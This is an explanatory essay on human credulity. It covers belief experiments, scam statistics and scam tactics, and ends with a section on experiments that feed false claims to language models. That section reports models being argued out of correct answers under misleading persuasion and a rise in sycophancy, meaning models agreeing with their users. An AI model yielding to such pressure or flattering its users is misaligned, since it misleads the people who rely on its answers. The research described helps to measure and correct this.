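In the first experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas thought they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A screen showed them 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", for eight seconds each. The supposed Hopi words were nonsense, so the students could not judge the sentences from what they already knew. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some of these trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as quickly as they could. In the test that followed, they could mark each sentence as true, as false, as one they had no information about, or as one they had never seen.

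| | Not interrupted | Interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| True sentences remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| True sentences remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False sentences remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| False sentences remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

The interruption did not harm memory for true sentences, but it cut correct answers about false ones by 20 percentage points. Only 12 of those points came from students remembering a false sentence as true, which is the error the Spinozan account predicts. The increase in this error fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). Each student saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the 33 per cent error rate for those sentences rests on roughly 70 answers.

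Gilbert and colleagues put nine new sentences into the test to check whether students had forgotten the interrupted sentences and guessed "true". Students called 8 per cent of the new sentences false and only 3 per cent true, so they had no general habit of guessing "true". They also took no longer to answer about interrupted sentences than about the others, which suggests that they did not feel especially unsure.

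A second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Twenty women watched videos of 16 smiling men. They had heard that the experimenters had put some of the men in a happy mood and others in a sad one. The word "true" or "false" appeared before or after each face to show whether the smile was sincere. Interruptions reduced correct answers about insincere smiles from 65 to 35 per cent, while correct answers about sincere smiles went from 60 to 65 per cent. Knowing in advance that a smile was false made no difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people may be unable to start from disbelief even when they have good reason to.

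These figures could also mean that the women were guessing. They had to choose between "true" and "false", so we can work out how often they called a smile sincere. After an interruption, they did so for about 65 per cent of both the sincere and the insincere men, so they could no longer tell the two apart. We would expect this if they had first believed every smile, but also if the tone had wiped out their memory of the label and they had then guessed, leaning towards "sincere". The Hopi study included new sentences as a check on guessing, but this test had no such check because it contained only faces the women had already seen.

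Both experiments measured memory for a label, which is not the same as belief. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, looked at what people did with false information. In two experiments, participants read about a criminal defendant and chose his sentence. In a third, they read about a college student and said how much they liked the student. Participants who read under time pressure or while doing another task were more likely to believe the false information. This is better evidence of belief than the Hopi study provides, because a participant who gives a longer sentence because of a false detail is acting on that detail.

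### Repetition and the illusory truth effect

People tend to judge a claim to be truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The third experiment by Gilbert and colleagues shows one form of this effect, and when repetition does not make a claim seem truer.

Thirty students learned 20 facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, such as that it has white fur. They saw each fact three times. They then read true and false sentences about glarks. They had to judge whether some of the sentences were true, and only had to read the others as fast as possible. About ten seconds after speed-reading a sentence, they sometimes saw it again and had to judge whether it was true.

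Students wrongly called 16.9 per cent of false sentences true when they had not seen them before, and 24.5 per cent when they had just speed-read them. Speed-reading also raised the share of true sentences they called true, from 91.6 to 95.9 per cent. A single repetition therefore made the students more likely to say "true" in general, but it reduced their discernment, the gap between the two rates, only from 74.7 to 71.4 percentage points.

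Judging a false sentence had the opposite effect, and students did better when they saw it again. Repetition is therefore more of a problem for readers who skim than for those who stop to ask whether a claim is true. Someone who scrolls past the same false headline twice may find it more convincing the second time, but will probably recognize it as false if they checked it the first time.

Gilbert and colleagues think that a student who speed-reads a false sentence stores it as true, and that this competes with what she learned earlier. A Cartesian could say instead that she never believed the sentence while skimming it, but that it felt familiar when she saw it again and she took the familiarity as a sign of truth. A student who had already judged the sentence would also find it familiar, but she could remember her judgment too. The glark experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

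The effect was also modest under favorable conditions, with a gap of seconds and an animal the students had little reason to care about. The experiment does not show that each further repetition would add another seven or eight points. It does show that knowing the right answer does not fully protect people from the effect, since the students had seen the correct fact three times only minutes before.

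### Claims that readers can evaluate

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, noticed that the Hopi sentences were unusual because a reader learns almost nothing from being told they are false. If "A tica is a fox" is false, a tica could still be any of countless other things. The reader can only store the sentence with a mental note that it is false, and an interruption may stop her from adding the note. Other falsehoods are easier to store. If "George owns a television" is false, George is unlike most people, and she can remember him as bookish without storing the sentence at all.

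The 1993 experiments had a similar limitation. According to Hasson and colleagues, Gilbert's team deliberately chose false statements that participants could not make true by negating them.

To test their explanation, Hasson and colleagues showed 20 Princeton students a series of faces, each with a true or false statement about the person. They had asked other students beforehand how much they would learn about a person from each statement. Learning that someone does not own a television, for example, is far more informative than learning that he does not drink tea for breakfast. A tone interrupted some of the trials, and the students later had to recall which statements were true.

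For statements like the one about tea, Hasson and colleagues found, as Gilbert's team had, that interrupted students remembered more of the false statements as true. For statements like the one about the television, they did not find this asymmetry. If all understanding began with belief, interruption should have led students to remember more false statements of both kinds as true.

A memory test can't show directly what someone thought while reading, so the second experiment measured a quicker reaction. Sixteen students read a statement about a man in a photograph and then decided as fast as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People recognize a word sooner when something they have just read has brought it to mind, so a student who believes that a man "thinks that things turn out for the best" should be quick to recognize "optimist". The students sometimes knew that the statement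 was true, sometimes knew that it was false, and sometimes did not find out until after the word task. If the Spinozan account is right, they should have responded as quickly after the uncertain statements as after the true ones, but they responded more slowly.

A Spinozan could reply that the students believed the undecided statements too, but less firmly than the ones they knew to be true. This is possible, but it gives up the idea that the mind stores a claim it has merely understood in the same way as one it has confirmed.

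In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) argue that the original Hopi experiment could not show whether plausibility affects initial belief. Most claims seem more or less likely as soon as we read them, even when they are new to us, but "A twyrin is a doctor" seems neither likely nor unlikely. If we believe statements before assessing them, plausibility should have no effect on initial belief. Vorms and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the data.

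The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which participants seemed to store as false from the start. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) had described the same pattern at a conference, in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, using claims about the real world. People mistook more falsehoods for truths than truths for falsehoods when the claims were plausible, and the reverse when they were implausible.

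This is the most serious evidence against the Spinozan account. Gilbert's team wrote that the strongest form of the account requires people to represent every idea as true first, whatever the circumstances. That form rules out an interrupted reader remembering an implausible truth as false.

### Mandelbaum's defense of the Spinozan account

Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, defends the strong form, arguing that the mind is built so that nobody can think of a claim, whether they read it or only imagine it, without believing it. He treats belief as a matter of degree, so he means that considering a claim raises a person's credence in it enough to generally affect what she does. On his account, rejecting a claim takes effort while believing it takes none, so a tired or distracted reader will be left with beliefs she would otherwise have rejected.

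One objection is that we can consider the claim that dogs are made of paper and feel sure we don't believe it. Mandelbaum replies that people often can't tell what they believe by looking inward. He separates belief from *endorsement*, a conscious decision to side with a claim. Someone may endorse the view that dogs are flesh and blood while unconsciously believing that they are made of paper. He accepts that people therefore believe many contradictions. Because he discounts what people report about their own beliefs, his case depends on showing that claims they merely consider affect their behavior.

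He draws some of his evidence from a study in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes. Ross and colleagues showed participants 25 pairs of notes, then told some that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 7. The experimenters then admitted that they had invented the scores. Participants given high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and those given low scores still thought they were worse. Wegner and colleagues later repeated the study but told participants beforehand that the scores would be invented, and the scores still influenced them.

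Mandelbaum argues that these people could not help believing the scores. The warning came in time and they had no reason to distrust it, so on the Cartesian account they should have been able to withhold belief. He also uses the result against a milder alternative, that people follow a rule of thumb to believe what they are told. People can usually drop a rule of thumb when told that it doesn't apply.

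However, a number can influence an estimate without anyone believing it. A buyer who hears a very high opening price may pay more than she had planned, even though she never thought the price was fair. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and Mandelbaum counts it as further evidence that people believe whatever they think about. The disagreement is partly about what "belief" means. The invented scores did produce beliefs if any lasting influence on judgment counts as one. But if believing a claim also requires being willing to rely on it, say by betting on it, the experiment doesn't show whether people believed the scores.

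Personality questionnaires also provide evidence. Knowles and Condon gave people 100 questions about themselves and found that those who tended to answer "yes" were faster than those who tended to answer "no". In a related study, people said "yes" more often when they also had to pick out the piano notes in a piece of music. Both results fit the idea that agreeing comes first and takes less effort than disagreeing. They are only indirectly relevant to reading, though, because someone who agrees that she is outgoing is describing herself rather than deciding whether to trust a text.

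Mandelbaum has two main replies to Hasson and colleagues. He argues that their account would require people to see into the future, because a reader must consider a claim before she can tell whether it would be informative if false. He asks why, if she can withhold belief while she finds out, she would ever mark a claim as true after hearing that it was false. But their account doesn't require her to do so. It allows her to withhold belief from either kind of claim, and the difference arises when she tries to store the fact that a claim is false. Learning that the statement about tea is false leaves her with little to store except the statement itself.

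He also suggests that false statements about televisions are more memorable. Learning that somebody has no television is surprising, so the students may have thought about it for longer and remembered it better. This explanation is reasonable, but if it were right, the students should have remembered those false statements better overall. Hasson and colleagues found no reliable difference, although with only 20 students they could have missed one. The objection does not apply to the experiment with "optimist", which did not test memory.

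The evidence therefore supports a weaker view than Mandelbaum's. Distracted people lean towards belief when a claim is plausible or when they have nothing to judge it by. The second case matters because a person reading an unfamiliar page about an obscure subject is in much the same position as a student reading about twyrins.

### Epistemic vigilance and the case against human gullibility

If plausibility affects people's response to a claim so early, they must be checking what they read against what they know. Dan Sperber and colleagues named such checking epistemic vigilance in 2010. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, divides it into an automatic check and a disposition to act on the result. As evidence that the check is automatic, Kubsch cites experiments in which people read more slowly when a claim contradicted what they knew, even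 though they had been told to ignore the contradiction.

Slower reading shows that the reader has noticed something, but she may still accept the claim if a confident tone or a professional layout overrides her doubt. Kubsch thinks that whether people are fooled depends on how they handle such doubts, and notes that no existing test measures this well. Questionnaires record how careful people say they usually are, and asking people to evaluate a text gives them a reason to be careful.

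In *How Gullible Are We*, Mercier (2017) reviews experiments suggesting that people compare messages with their background beliefs and adjust their trust to the competence and goodwill of the source. He uses this evidence of vigilance to challenge a long tradition, running from ancient Greece to Marxism and some modern social psychology, that portrays people as strongly gullible. By this he means that they defer too much and so accept messages that harm them. He argues that reasonably well-adapted creatures would not be like this, because anyone who believed every harmful message would be easy to exploit.

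Mercier is concerned with what people end up believing, while Gilbert's interruption experiments were designed to expose what happens before people finish thinking. Someone who believed a claim for half a second and then rejected it would not be strongly gullible in Mercier's sense. The two conflict only if people often stop at that early point in ordinary life, as someone reading the news while cooking might.

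Trusting people can also be hard to fool. In a review of Mercier's later book on the subject, Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at working out whom to trust. She attributes this to practice, since people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes getting hurt. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who is good at spotting cheats can trust others at less risk. The reader in the earlier example who accepted 70 claims out of 100 could likewise be both trusting and discerning.

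Vigilance can fail in ways that Mercier's evolutionary argument doesn't rule out. Readers who check claims against their background beliefs will reject a true claim if those beliefs are wrong, and they have little to check against if they know nothing about the subject. The cues people use to judge a source can also become unreliable. Stammering and evasiveness may be good reasons to distrust a stranger, but Kubsch points out that AI systems write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right.

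### When trusting by default makes sense

Reader A in the earlier example, who accepted claims readily, made fewer mistakes than Reader B when most claims were true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine builds on a similar observation in his *truth-default theory*, which is that people presume others are honest unless something triggers suspicion. If 95 per cent of messages are honest, someone who assumes every message is honest will be correct 95 per cent of the time.

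Doing better than a trusting reader, who believes every message, is surprisingly hard. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 messages are honest and 50 are dishonest, so the trusting reader makes 50 mistakes. A more suspicious reader correctly doubts half of the dishonest messages but also wrongly doubts a tenth of the honest ones. She misses 25 dishonest messages and misjudges 95 honest ones, making 120 mistakes in total.

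To put this generally, let p be the share of messages that are honest, h the share of dishonest messages that a reader correctly doubts, and f the share of honest messages that she wrongly doubts. Her suspicion makes her more accurate than a reader who trusts everything only if

(1 − p)h > pf.

When p is 0.95, h must be more than 19 times f. A reader who doubts even 6 per cent of honest messages cannot meet this condition, because she would have to doubt more than 100 per cent of the dishonest ones.

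Gilbert and colleagues make a similar point about the Spinozan librarian, whose system works best when most books are nonfiction. So a bias towards belief may be an efficient way to read, even if the Spinozan account of its origin is wrong.

But this arithmetic gives every mistake the same weight, and someone who is right to trust almost everyone can still lose their savings to a scam. If believing a dishonest message does 20 times as much harm as doubting an honest one, the trusting reader's 50 mistakes do 1,000 units of harm. The suspicious reader's mistakes do 595 units, 95 from doubting honest messages and 500 from believing dishonest ones.

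The figure of 95 per cent is also an average, and a reader often knows that a particular message is not average. An honest message can still be false, because its author may be mistaken. This matters for chatbots, whose errors may have nothing to do with lying. Kubsch cites an audit in which doctors judged 5 to 13 per cent of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions to be unsafe. A patient who trusted every answer would usually come to no harm, but that is a high risk to take when deciding whether to stop a medicine.

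Philosophers have debated whether default trust is justified as well as useful. On one view, a person may believe what others tell her unless she has a reason for doubt, much as she may believe her eyes. Gilbert and colleagues quote the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who held that seeing a tree already includes believing that it is there. They extend the idea to language, noting that some theorists have called testimony a kind of "vicarious observation". It is also hard to see how a child could learn anything if she first needed proof that her parents were reliable, because to gather that proof she would have to understand and trust much of what people said.

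Critics regard default trust as a license for gullibility. A speaker, unlike a tree, may have an interest in deceiving people, so they think a listener needs some positive reason to trust a speaker. The two sides disagree less in practice than this suggests, because a defender of default trust can require readers to stay alert for warning signs, and a critic can allow that a familiar, usually reliable source is reason enough. They disagree most about strangers who show no signs of dishonesty and offer no evidence of reliability, as is often the case with an unfamiliar web page.

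Kubsch suggests judging readers by how they use the evidence available to them. By this standard, trusting a claim that turns out to be false is reasonable if the reader had no reason to doubt it, but trusting an answer because it sounds confident is a mistake even if the answer is true. This fits the distinction between credulity and gullibility, since readers are at fault only when they ignore signs they could have used. If the Spinozan account were right, nobody could prevent the first moment of belief, so it would be unreasonable to blame readers for it. We could still blame them for not pausing afterwards when a great deal was at stake.

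### How people check web pages and chatbots

In *lateral reading*, a practice that Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew have studied, a reader goes beyond what she already knows by leaving a page to see what other sources say about it. Kubsch counts this as part of the same scrutiny as thinking a claim through. A lateral reader of Germain's hot-dog ranking would not spend long on the article, which might be well written and free of contradictions. She would search for the contest, find that nobody else had reported it, and look up who ran the site.

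Lateral reading supplies knowledge that the reader lacks, and the automatic check is weakest when that knowledge is missing. It works less well when no other source covers the subject, because the claim may be false or only obscure. It can also mislead if the other pages copied the first one. And it takes time, so a reader who did it for every sentence would lose most of the benefit of learning from others.

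A chatbot makes checking less likely in a different way, by giving the reader a finished answer instead of a list of pages. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested how people respond when such an answer is false, in an experiment that McVerry (2026) describes for Penn State University in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a sample question, received incorrect information, and rated how credible the chatbot was. The chatbot's style was highly conversational for some participants and less conversational for others.

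Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. This held even for claims that Liao called ridiculous, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers think that people normally expect machines to lack human intuition and judgment, and that a personable style weakens this expectation. Most adults know enough about cancer to doubt the ginger claim, so the result suggests that checking whether a claim is plausible may not be enough to protect people.

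McVerry reports the direction of this effect but not its size, so we can't tell whether the conversational chatbot convinced many people of the ginger claim or only made them somewhat less dismissive. Someone could also rate a chatbot as credible without being willing to give up chemotherapy.

The experiment also compared ways of encouraging people to check. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, which was optional for some and required for others before they could continue. A final group had neither. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among participants who clicked the button, which nearly half did when it was optional.

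People who chose to click may have been more skeptical to begin with, so their results don't show that checking made them more skeptical. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone had to click it. But all the chatbot's answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether either button helped people tell true answers from false ones or only made them more suspicious.

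## Records and field studies of people who fall for scams

If believing a claim involves being willing to rely on it, losing money to a scam looks like strong evidence of belief, stronger than marking a statement as true in a laboratory. But most of this evidence comes from complaints to government agencies, which collect them to catch criminals and warn the public, not to find out what victims believed.

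### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, with losses up 26 per cent from 2024. Fraud made up 45 per cent of the complaints and 85 per cent of the losses. The table shows some of the main types, with the average loss per complaint in the last column.

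| Type of crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing or spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 million | $118,500 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2,135 million | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | $123,000 |
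| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |

*Phishing* means sending messages that appear to come from a legitimate company and ask for passwords or personal details. In *business email compromise*, a criminal takes over or imitates a business contact's account to divert a payment.

Phishing produces the most complaints but has a low average loss. One likely reason is that people can report fake messages that didn't fool them. Another is that the FBI gives each complaint only one type, so a theft that began with a phishing email may appear under another type.

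A complaint doesn't always represent a person who fell for a scam. Some people complain more than once, and some file on behalf of a business. Some losses also involve no deception, since a criminal can steal customers' records from a company without tricking any of the customers.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a separate database. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. More than a million of the 2025 reports concerned impostors, but investment scams accounted for about half the reported losses. The database also includes complaints made to other bodies, including the FBI's IC3, so adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some losses twice.

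A *victimization survey* asks a sample of people about crimes they experienced, whether or not they reported them. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs one that asks people aged 16 and over in England and Wales about the past year. From this survey, the ONS estimated that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. In the same year, the national reporting service received 348,944 fraud reports directly, about one for every 13 frauds in the survey estimate. The ratio is rough because the survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes.

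The survey has a different weakness as a measure of credulity, which is that it counts frauds in which the victim may not have been deceived. About 2.8 million of the 4.5 million frauds involved bank and credit accounts, usually because someone had obtained or used the victim's details. The victim may have typed those details into a fake website, or a thief may have copied her card. The remaining 1.7 million are closer to what people mean by falling for a scam, although they include goods that arrived faulty. Many victims also end up losing nothing. In the survey for the year to March 2025, the ONS estimated that 3 million of 4.2 million frauds involved a loss, and that victims got all their money back in 2.1 million of those.

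### How much goes unreported

The FTC cites research showing that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. If people reported 4.8 per cent of the money they lost in 2024, the total lost was about $260 billion. That calculation assumes that someone who lost $200,000 is no more likely to complain than someone who lost $20, which seems wrong. The FTC's own highest estimate for 2024 is $195.9 billion.

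Other estimates differ widely. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the 2025 total at over seven times the losses reported to the FBI. FOX 13 News' *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors* gives the FTC's 2024 estimate for people over 60 alone as $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, compared with $2.4 billion in reported losses. We can conclude that most losses go unreported, but the actual amount is very uncertain, since the FTC's high estimate is about eight times its low one.

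Under-reporting also distorts comparisons. Suppose 1,000 older people and 1,000 younger people lose money to the same scam, and 10 per cent of the older victims complain but only 5 per cent of the younger ones. The agency receives 100 complaints from the older group and 50 from the younger, so older people look twice as vulnerable even though the same number in each group lost money. Changes in reporting can also distort trends over time. Direct reports of fraud in England and Wales rose by 15 per cent in the year to June 2026, and the ONS attributes some of the recent growth in reports to improvements in the reporting system.

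### Age, the chance of falling for a scam and the size of the loss

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI in 2025 and lost $7.7 billion, more than any other age group on both counts. These totals are not enough to confirm the common view that older people are easy to fool, because the group covers everyone from 60 upwards, while most of the others cover only ten years. Complaints also don't record how many people encountered a scam and ignored it.

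By contrast, Fletcher (2025), in *FTC Data Insights*, found that adults under 60 are more likely than older adults to report losing money to fraud, although the typical loss increases with age. In the 2024 reports, the median loss among people aged 80 and over was more than $1,600. The FTC suggests that older adults may be better at avoiding losses from scams, or more inclined to report scams that cost them nothing.

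Older adults may also encounter different scams from younger adults, or fewer of them. A group can therefore have fewer victims even if its members are more likely to fall for the scams they encounter and lose more money overall. In a hypothetical example, 400 of 1,000 younger adults come across a fake online shop, and 5 per cent of those buy from it, losing $200 each. Meanwhile, 100 of 1,000 older adults get a call about a fake security problem, and 10 per cent of those fall for it, losing $10,000 each. The younger group has 20 victims and loses $4,000 in total, while the older group has 10 victims and loses $100,000.

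How much a person loses depends heavily on how much money they have. Dividing the investment losses reported to the FBI by the number of complaints gives the following averages.

| Age | Investment complaints | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 6,102 | $26,700 |
| 30–39 | 10,996 | $51,400 |
| 40–49 | 13,737 | $83,900 |
| 50–59 | 12,773 | $136,900 |
| 60 and over | 16,926 | $207,900 |

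The average loss for people over 60 is nearly eight times that for people in their twenties. The older group had probably had longer to save, and some could empty a retirement account, so the gap is not evidence that they believed the scammer eight times as firmly. A small number of very large losses also account for most of the money lost. According to Quartz (2026), losses of $100,000 or more made up 68 per cent of the total losses that people over 60 reported to the FTC in 2024.

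The type of scam varies with age too. Fletcher found that younger adults were much more likely to report losses to online shopping, investment and job scams. The FTC found that older adults were much more likely to lose money to fake technical support, prize and lottery scams, romance scams and government impersonation. Complaints to the FBI fit this pattern. People over 60 filed more than half of the technical support complaints that gave an age, but only about 13 per cent of the employment ones. A fake job offer is unlikely to interest someone who has retired, so falling for one scam and ignoring another may have little to do with how readily a person believes things in general.

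After adjusting for other factors, the ONS found lower odds of experiencing fraud among people with no educational qualifications and in households with incomes under £10,400, and higher odds among women and disabled people. Poorer people may have fewer accounts and cards for criminals to exploit, and card fraud often doesn't require the victim to believe anything false. The findings therefore don't show that education makes people gullible.

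### Measuring deception with a mock scam

To find out how often people fall for a particular message, we need to know how many received it. In a field experiment, researchers know this number because they send out harmless imitation scams themselves. An employer might send staff a fake phishing email and record who clicks the link and who then enters a password. Researchers can also telephone people, pretend to represent a government agency, and note how much each person is willing to reveal.

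The failure rate in a phishing test depends on which action counts as being deceived. If 1,000 employees receive the email, 90 click the link and 30 enter a password, the rate is 9 per cent counting clicks or 3 per cent counting passwords. Someone might click out of curiosity or to check whether the page looks genuine. Entering a password is better evidence that they believed the message, although they could also have typed it out of habit without considering who was asking.

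A low rate for one message can still mean a high risk over time. If each message has a 3 per cent chance of getting someone's password, and the chances are independent, the probability that she gives it away at least once in 20 messages is

1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46.

The real figure would probably be lower, because some people fall for these messages repeatedly and others almost never do. An experimenter can check this by sending the same people several messages. Assigning the messages at random would also show how much the response depends on the wording and how much on the reader. For example, a notice about vacation days may fool someone who would never open one about a lottery.

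To measure discernment, the experimenter would also need to count how many genuine notices each employee ignored. A mock scam also has to stop before it causes real harm, so it can test only how people respond to the early steps of a fraud. Someone who tells a caller her date of birth might still refuse to empty her bank account.

### How a scam works on a person

Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other kind of fraud the FBI tracks, and they often unfold slowly. The scammer makes contact through a text message, social media, an advertisement or a dating app. He may not need to identify credulous people in advance, because he can message many strangers and continue with those who reply.

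He then builds trust by moving the conversation to a messaging platform and often introducing the victim to an investment group whose members pose as knowledgeable insiders. Some groups use AI-generated videos of celebrities or chief executives. This step works mainly by changing what the victim believes. The group fakes the evidence of competence and honesty that a vigilant reader looks for. It can also isolate the victim, because the members she asks for a second opinion may be the scammer's accomplices, and no outsider will see the private chat and warn her.

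Next, the victim sends cryptocurrency to a fake trading platform, which shows her a profit. A modest first payment makes this step easier to take, because she can treat it as a test. Unfortunately, the scammer controls the result. Suppose she thinks the platform is as likely to be genuine as fake. A genuine platform might show a profit in the first month half the time, whereas a fake one would always show it. The profit should then lower her credence that the platform is genuine:

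P(genuine | profit) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.33.

An investor who never considers that the platform might be fake will take her profit as a sign that her advisers are good at trading. She is responding to evidence but has left out the most important explanation. The scammers use the fake profits, along with offers of loans, to encourage larger investments.

When the victim tries to withdraw her money, the scammers demand taxes and fees before releasing it. By this point she may doubt the whole story but still pay in the hope of getting her money. If her account shows $200,000 and the fee is $5,000, paying seems worthwhile if she thinks her chance of getting the money is above 2.5 per cent. This reasoning is dangerous because a scammer can display any balance he likes, so a larger one should make her more suspicious. Other scammers later offer to recover the lost funds. The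 FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams in 2025.

Fear plays a larger part in impersonation scams. The scammer claims to represent a bank or government agency, warns the victim of an urgent problem, such as a threat to her account, and tries to persuade her to transfer her money to protect it. The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) notes the irony that these scams exploit older adults' vigilance about their money. The victim is alert to fraud but trusts the scammer to tell her where it is coming from. The FTC reports that among people over 60 who lost more than $100,000 this way, combined losses rose from $55 million in 2020 to $445 million in 2024.

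The false alarm changes her beliefs, and the urgency gives her less time to question them. Time pressure likewise made participants in one of Gilbert's experiments more likely to believe false information about a college student. Fear can also make a doubtful claim worth acting on. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that thieves are about to take $30,000, her expected loss is $1,500, so spending ten minutes on the phone is sensible. Staying on the line at first gives the caller a chance to convince her, but it doesn't show that she already believes him.

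Other scams rely on obligation. In business email compromise, an employee may receive a message, apparently from the chief executive, telling her to wire money to a new account. She needn't have any opinion about whether the payment is wise, because making it is part of her job. Her only false belief may be about who sent the message. In a distress scam, which combines obligation with fear, the criminal imitates the voice of a relative in trouble, sometimes with AI voice cloning.

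Fear can make people comply with a criminal even when they believe nothing false. In *sextortion*, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim does what he asks. He may actually have the images, or he may be lying about it. Adults in their twenties filed 22,061 reports of sextortion with the FBI in 2025, compared with 6,121 from people over 60. A victim who pays to keep a real photograph private is being coerced and may understand her situation perfectly well, so her payment isn't evidence of gullibility.

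### Why an implausible opening can help the scammer

Many scam emails begin with a story that hardly anyone would believe, such as a foreign official who needs help moving a fortune. The security researcher Cormac Herley argues that this can help the scammer. Sending another million emails costs very little, but answering each reply takes time. The scammer loses money on people who answer a few messages and then become suspicious, so he benefits from an opening that puts them off.

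Suppose a scammer sends a million emails. Each reply costs him $20 worth of time, and each person who eventually pays sends him $2,000.

| | Plausible opening | Implausible opening |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who pay | 10 | 8 |
| Money received | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| Cost of answering replies | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Profit | $0 | $14,000 |

The implausible email loses the scammer two paying victims but saves him 900 conversations. Each conversation costs him $20 and each victim pays $2,000, so he needs at least 1 per cent of repliers to pay to break even. The plausible email only just reaches that level, while the implausible one reaches 8 per cent.

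The argument holds only if people who reply to an absurd message are unusually likely to pay. This seems reasonable, although some may reply as a joke or to waste the scammer's time. The argument applies best to scams that begin with mass mailings and require a lot of labor later. A criminal who pretends to be a victim's bank, by contrast, has good reason to sound as plausible as possible.

If the argument is right, we can infer little from the crudeness of a scam about how credulous people are in general. In the example, 999,900 of the million recipients never reply to the implausible email. Anyone who looked only at the eight people who paid would badly misjudge how readers respond to it.

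AI could weaken the scammer's reason for using such a filter. The FBI describes investment scammers using AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly. If this reduced the cost of each reply in the example to $1, the plausible email would earn a profit of $19,000 and the implausible one $15,900. The scammer would do better to write a convincing message, even though skeptics would also reply.

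## Experiments that put false claims in front of models

Records of fraud don't show what victims thought of an offer before the scammer tried to persuade them. Experiments on language models can compare answers with and without a false claim. A researcher can ask a model a question, then ask a new instance the same question with a false page in its context. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from the page. People can't take the same test twice in this way because they remember the first attempt.

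### How far a reader should move

A changed answer is not automatically a mistake. Anyone who reads a claim in a source that tends to be right should become at least a little more confident in it. The rule that gave the walker a credence of 0.7 in the bridge closure also determines the size of this change, and it is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader's *prior* odds are her odds before she reads the source, and her *posterior* odds are her odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more likely the source would be to make the claim if the claim were true than if it were false.

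If a reader gives a claim a 1 per cent chance of being true, her odds are 1 to 99. Seeing it in a source that is five times more likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false should raise her odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 4.8 per cent. She should still think the claim is almost certainly false. If she had started at 50 per cent, the same source should have raised her probability to 83 per cent. To raise the 1 per cent claim to that level, a source would have to be about 500 times more likely to make the claim if it were true.

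A model can therefore go wrong by overrating the source or by neglecting what it already knew. Most experiments record only whether the model accepted the claim. A model that raised its probability for a false claim from 1 to 5 per cent and one that raised it from 1 to 45 per cent might both still answer "false", although the second moved much too far. The rule is more useful for comparing conditions, such as whether a model should trust a hospital record more than a forum post.

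### Text that contradicts a model's training

Germain's hot-dog ranking contradicted nothing that the chatbots had learned. Testing whether a model will abandon something it has learned requires factual questions that it can already answer correctly. Xu, Lin and colleagues, in *The Earth is Flat because*, collected such questions and then tried to talk models out of their answers over several turns of conversation. Ignorance alone can't explain a wrong answer at the end, because the model gave the right one at the start.

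A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test of this kind, but it would also reject a correct report that a bridge had closed since its training ended. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chen and Lee, 2025) therefore tests models with both misleading arguments against right answers and valid corrections of wrong ones. This comes close to measuring discernment, since a good reader should accept the corrections and reject the misleading arguments.

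Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o answered only 27 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Tan and colleagues also found that *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user, was increasing in newer open-source models. We therefore can't assume that each generation of models resists false claims better than the last.

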